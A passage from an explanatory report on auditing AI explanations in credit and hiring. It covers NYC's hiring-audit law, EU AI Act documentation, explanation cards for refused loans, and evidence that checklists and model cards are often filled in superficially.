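Few employers seem to publish the required material. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

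The city had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city agency had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

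### What an auditor needs to reproduce an explanation

An auditor needs more to reproduce an explanation than to recalculate an impact ratio. The table compares those needs with the documentation listed in Annex IV, the most detailed list among these rules.

| Item in the record | What it should contain | In Annex IV? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model file and the decision threshold | Version, yes |
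| Data | The applicant's values as the model received them; source of the training data | Training data only |
| Method settings | Software version, number of samples, weights or distance measure | Not by name |
| Reference data | The cases used for comparison, and how the software filled in missing features | Not by name |
| Random seed | The number that fixes the software's random choices | Not by name |
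| Group results | Group definitions, numbers of cases and errors, smallest gap the test could detect | Accuracy by group |
| Known limits | Where the model or explanation is unreliable | For the model |
| Sign-off | Who approved the result, and when | For test reports |

Annex IV also requires a description of the technical measures that help users interpret a system's output. An authority could read this to include explanation software, but a provider could satisfy the wording without recording a seed or reference data.

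An attribution can depend on the reference data even when the calculation involves no randomness. For the same model and decision, the attribution for the refused loan applicant's savings ranged from −0.4 to 0 depending on the reference data. An auditor who has the model but not the reference data can't tell whether the lender calculated its attribution correctly. When software samples feature subsets or altered cases, the result also depends on the random seed. Even with the same seed, a later version of the software might give a different result, so the lender should store the original explanation as well.

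Annex IV documentation describes a system as a whole, so it can be complete and still leave out the decision an auditor wants to examine. Other provisions require some of the missing records to be kept, but for different lengths of time. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws specify a different period. If a lender deletes its logs after six months and the applicant complains after a year, an auditor may have the model but no reliable record of the inputs it used for that applicant.

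A lender can delete sensitive data, such as each person's ethnicity, and still keep the number of cases and errors for each group, with the date and model version. An auditor could later recalculate the error rates from these records, but could not check whether the lender had assigned people to the right groups.

### When another company holds the evidence

The company that owes an explanation often doesn't have this record. In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the credit agency had the formula and the data. The CJEU's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling dealt with part of this problem by treating a credit agency's score as itself an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it. The customer can then demand an explanation from the agency.

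Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, while the provider prepares the technical documentation. Providers must also give these organisations instructions for interpreting the output, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. If Article 86 already applies, a lender may owe customers an explanation more than a year before its supplier has to provide those instructions.

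US bank regulators acknowledge that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methodology. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve still expects a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. Auditors of hiring tools in New York also had trouble getting such information from vendors.

A bank that can send its own test cases to a vendor's model can calculate counterfactuals and attributions without seeing the code. It can also compare the model's predictions with its own borrowers' repayments. But it can't find out how the vendor labelled the training data or reproduce an old explanation after the vendor replaces the model. The contract would have to require the vendor to disclose its labelling procedures and to keep each old version of the model available for as long as customers can challenge decisions made with it.

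## Checklists for explanations, and what they miss

The laws on lending and hiring give little guidance on how to judge whether an explanation is good, and researchers have tried to fill this gap with checklists. The best-known forerunner is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes a model card as a summary of a trained model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Model cards do not document the explanations of individual decisions.

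Independent judges use the *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, part of the explainable AI toolkit XAITK, to decide whether an explanation is accurate, plausible, clear, suitably detailed and useful to its intended user. They judge the explanation in advance, without observing anyone use it. According to XAITK, data on the checklist's reliability would be valuable.

### Four current instruments

Four newer instruments go into more detail. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* covers a whole AI system. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), the position paper that includes the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, proposes five questions for judging research papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists ten items that a study using attribution should report. *We Need Explanation Cards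 to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider of an explanation attach a card stating what the reader can conclude from the explanation.

| Instrument | Content | Who fills it in | How someone could show that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoresheet | Access to code, data and developers; reliability of explanations; questions the system can answer | Anyone who specifies or assesses a system | Put the questions to the system; look for explanations that don't fit its behaviour |
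| Five-point checklist | Clear definition, falsifiable claims, faithfulness, real application, tests with users | Authors and reviewers of a paper | Mostly by argument |
| Reporting checklist | Model output, reference data, settings, test results, known weaknesses | Researchers who report an attribution | Recalculate the attribution and the tests |
| Explanation card | The range in which an explanation holds, and what may void it | The provider of the explanation | Query the model within that range |

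The scoresheet has only two grades for the reliability of explanations, low and high, plus a space for the steps taken to ensure it. The scoresheet paper suggests testing reliability by looking for two cases that the system treats differently even though its explanation mentions only features they share. In the original loan model, "your income is high" would fail as an explanation of the refusal, because an approved applicant can have the same income.

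But an assessor can choose "high" without running this test. In one of the paper's examples, a robot planner was rated "high" because its explanations came directly from the planner. A lender could make the same argument for SHAP values computed directly from its model, even though Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such values can mislead people about nearby cases. The scoresheet was more useful for ChatGPT, which could answer many kinds of question about its travel recommendations, but the completed sheet recorded that no information was available on any steps to make those answers reflect ChatGPT's real reasons.

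Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to reject vague aims such as "helps trust" and to check whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. They also want faithfulness tests that match the paper's purpose and evaluation with people in the intended setting. They accept that perhaps no paper satisfies all five criteria, so reviewers still have to decide how many are enough.

An answer on the reporting checklist is easier to check because another researcher with the same model and data could use it to repeat the calculation. Sarpong and Commey require disclosure of the reference data, the treatment of missing features, the number of samples and the random seeds, most of which the EU's AI Act doesn't name. They give a credit-risk example with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases. It includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so SHAP may understate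 their joint effect.

### A card for a refused loan

Explanation cards address the conclusions that people draw from an explanation. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan relies on the assumptions that exceeding the recommended change would also work, in case she ends up with $15,000, and that other small changes won't matter, since she will be two years older and have a higher income. She may also assume that similar people get the same advice, and pass it on to a friend.

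The counterfactual alone supports none of these assumptions. The model might approve $14,000 and refuse $15,000, or approve her at 32 and refuse her at 34. Günther and colleagues add the missing information to the explanation. They demonstrate this with a decision tree trained on German credit data, which lists amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM).

The card begins with the counterfactual: the system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and the applicant should open a savings account and save 100 DM. This advice also holds for savings above 100 DM, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The applicant's housing and other loans don't affect it. The advice may no longer hold if the applicant changes jobs or the number of dependants changes.

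A second card, for a tree that predicts whether someone has a high income, has different answers. It recommends that a person with a bachelor's degree get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25.

| Assumption | Loan card | Income card |
|---|---|---|
| More of the change also works | Yes, for any savings above 100 DM | Yes for working hours, but not for education beyond a master's degree |
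| Small other changes do not matter | True of housing and other loans; a checking account, a new job or more dependants may void the advice | True of marital status; a new occupation may void the advice |
| Similar people get the same advice | Yes, if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM | Yes, if they are aged 33–52, have a bachelor's degree and work 25–31 hours a week |

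Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could keep them from getting the loan, or that a doctorate could undo the benefit of a master's degree. Both conditions can matter to someone who follows the advice.

A decision tree makes the range easy to find. Each test on the path to a decision sets a limit on one feature, such as "savings above 100 DM", and together the limits form a box in which every case gets the same decision. In symbols, a counterfactual x′ is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u, with x′ between them, such that

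f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

where f is the score and t the approval threshold. For similar applicants, the provider looks for a box around the original applicant x₀ in which everyone is refused but the same change, x′ − x₀, would get them approved.

Günther and colleagues prove that for continuous functions, a counterfactual with either kind of box is informative as their earlier work defines it, because it rules out some predictions for other people. A promise that more savings will also work isn't enough on its own, because it covers only people who match the recommended profile exactly in everything except savings, and a random sample almost never includes one. Even a tiny box counts as informative, but the card gives its size, so the applicant can see that the advice is fragile.

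The loan card still has gaps. Its advice is to save 100 DM, but the stated range for that advice is above 100 DM, so someone with exactly that amount can't be sure it applies. Age appears only in the description of similar applicants, so a 26-year-old can't tell whether the advice will still hold after their next birthday, which is the kind of change that motivated the card. The card also has no line about retraining, although a new model can invalidate the advice even if nothing about the applicant changes. Both counterfactual cards come from single decision trees, and a lender whose model has several hundred trees would need a different way to find the box.

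The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. If a plot of SHAP values against age slopes upwards, the doctor may conclude that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, the plot slopes upwards but the patient's predicted risk falls with age, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features.

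To expose such cases, the card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. The software then varies each patient's age, keeps everything else fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot roughly as the effect of age on the prediction only if the lines are close together. The lines describe only those patients, so another patient in the same range could fall outside them.

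Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment is encouraging, because people who saw guaranteed ranges answered far more questions correctly than people who saw single values. But those participants did not also have to work through a list of exceptions.

### How people fill in checklists

There is little evidence about the use of these four instruments, and the scoresheet has been used only by its authors. Research checklists and model cards have a longer record. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. Authors had to answer 23 checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and to justify a "no" where the topic applied to their paper.

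In the main track, 44.9% of the justifications for "no" answers were poor, meaning very short or empty. About 6% of all checklists contradicted themselves, for instance by giving incompatible answers to a general question and its sub-questions. 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Readers can't check an empty justification, though the research behind it may still have been careful.

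Incentives may explain some of this. In an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Some authors had given the same answer to every question. An author who notices the pattern has a reason to tick "yes" regardless of the true answer, though the pattern may exist only because better papers deserved more "yes" answers. Most answers were also "yes" in the 234 checklists described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024).

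Model cards have similar gaps. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and how its developers measured performance. Only about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially, and over 80% had nothing on interpretability. Usage information appeared under 97 different headings, which makes cards hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues add that developers often update a model without updating its documentation.

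*AdaQE-CG* (2026) likewise found almost nothing on safety and ethics in model cards, but it also found almost no performance figures. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so they don't give a reliable overall rate for performance figures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated inventories of models' components and sources. Basic identification was nearly always present, while the fields taken from model cards had the largest gaps. Information about data was present for 65% of models with a linked research paper and 35% of those without one.

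A complete card can also be wrong, and counting filled-in fields would not reveal the errors. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others got when they used the models.

These figures also don't show whether checklists change what people do, which would require comparing similar projects with and without one. Jinnath and Zhao report that Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and 2024 and found that attitudes towards reproducibility were gradually improving, but attitudes can improve for many reasons besides checklists.

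### What a completed checklist can hide

A lender can complete a checklist honestly and still give a misleading picture. Sarpong and Commey require at least one measure of faithfulness but let the researcher choose which. A lender might give "bankruptcy" as the reason for refusing the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a default. That explanation does badly on comprehensiveness, but the lender could meet the requirement by reporting only sufficiency.

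Some criteria also conflict. The *Explanation Goodness Checklist* includes both accuracy and plausibility, but an accurate explanation of a faulty model should look implausible. Faithfulness can also conflict with stability, since a faithful ranking of reasons may have to change after the model is retrained. A checklist that lists each criterion separately doesn't help the lender decide which one to give up when two conflict.

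The right choice depends on the user, yet many checklists have no place to record who the user is. The scoresheet doesn't separate users by role, because people often switch between roles. Assessors are instead advised to identify the users and their goals before they start. An elderly person with a domestic robot, for example, needs less information about how it works than the agency that certifies it. But the finished sheet has no field for the user, so a reader can't tell whose needs a tick refers to.

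van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues (2022), in *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, describe a lender where this matters. Floryn, a Dutch company that lends to small businesses, gives SHAP-based information to both its risk officers and its sales officers. Risk officers compare the model's reasoning with their own decisions, and attribution suits that task. Sales officers use the same information when they talk to applicants, who may want to know what would change the result. A single box for "explanation provided" would count both uses as equally well served.

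Without a pass mark, even a measurement may not show whether an explanation is good enough. In Sarpong and Commey's credit example, the infidelity is 0.012. Infidelity is an average of squared errors, so the typical error is its square root, about 0.11. The attributions therefore misjudge changes in the predicted probability of default by about 11 percentage points. That may be tolerable for exploring a model but too much for choosing the reasons to give in a refusal notice. The checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), comes with instructions that "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. This encourages honest answers, but it also means a paper generally can't fail on the checklist alone.

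Providers usually grade their own explanations. The older *Explanation Goodness Checklist* is an exception because it relies on independent judges. The explanation card is written by the lender that refused the loan. An auditor who can query the model can check the card with random cases from the stated range, provided the lender answers from its real model. An applicant without that access has to trust the card.

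The hardest problem for a checklist is a harm that nobody thought to include. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared two conference checklists against a list of 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate AI. The ACL checklist, which EMNLP uses, covered eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covered six, while 14 were in neither.

None of the four explanation instruments explicitly requires error rates for different groups. Even tests that compare groups can leave one out, as Amsterdam's did with applicants who had children. The people who write a checklist also influence what it omits. Van den Berg and colleagues drew on published research and 15 interviews with employees of Floryn and a bank, but interviewed no loan applicants.

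### Making an item testable

Checklists have nevertheless helped in other fields, where people under pressure skip steps they know. In surgery, an early study in eight hospitals recorded fewer deaths and complications after teams adopted the World Health Organization's safety checklist. A later, larger study in Ontario found no significant improvement after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, so having a list isn't enough. One advantage of surgical checklists is that someone else in the room can immediately check the items, such as the patient's identity.

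Specific checklist items make omissions visible in AI research too. Sarpong and Commey require measures of both stability and faithfulness, but their credit example reports only infidelity. Readers can spot the missing stability measure because the checklist requires one. Jinnath and Zhao could count contradictions only because the conference had published the answers in a standard form. They recommend a minimum word count for justifications, but requiring a measurement would help more. A minimum word count would prevent empty answers, but a longer answer can be just as uninformative.

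Consider the item "explanations are stable". A lender could tick it because SHAP returns the same numbers twice, while its advice to applicants fails after every update. For refused applicants who act on advice, a testable version would be:

> Before each model update, an internal auditor randomly selects 500 applicants who received advice in the past 12 months and runs the profiles recommended to them through the new model. If the new model rejects more than 15, the lender honours the old advice or postpones the update.

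The limit of 15 allows for chance. If the new model would refuse 5% of all recommended profiles, the lender has about a 2% chance of passing. If it would refuse 2%, the chance is about 95%. If the advice survived only as often as Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals did in the home-equity experiment, the new model would refuse about 240 of the 500 profiles, and the lender would clearly fail.

The lender still has to defend its choice of 15, and an auditor who needs the same attribution on every run needs a separate checklist item. A lender could also pass by telling everyone to save far more than necessary, since larger changes often survive retraining better. The checklist would therefore need another item limiting how far the advice may exceed the smallest change the lender can find.
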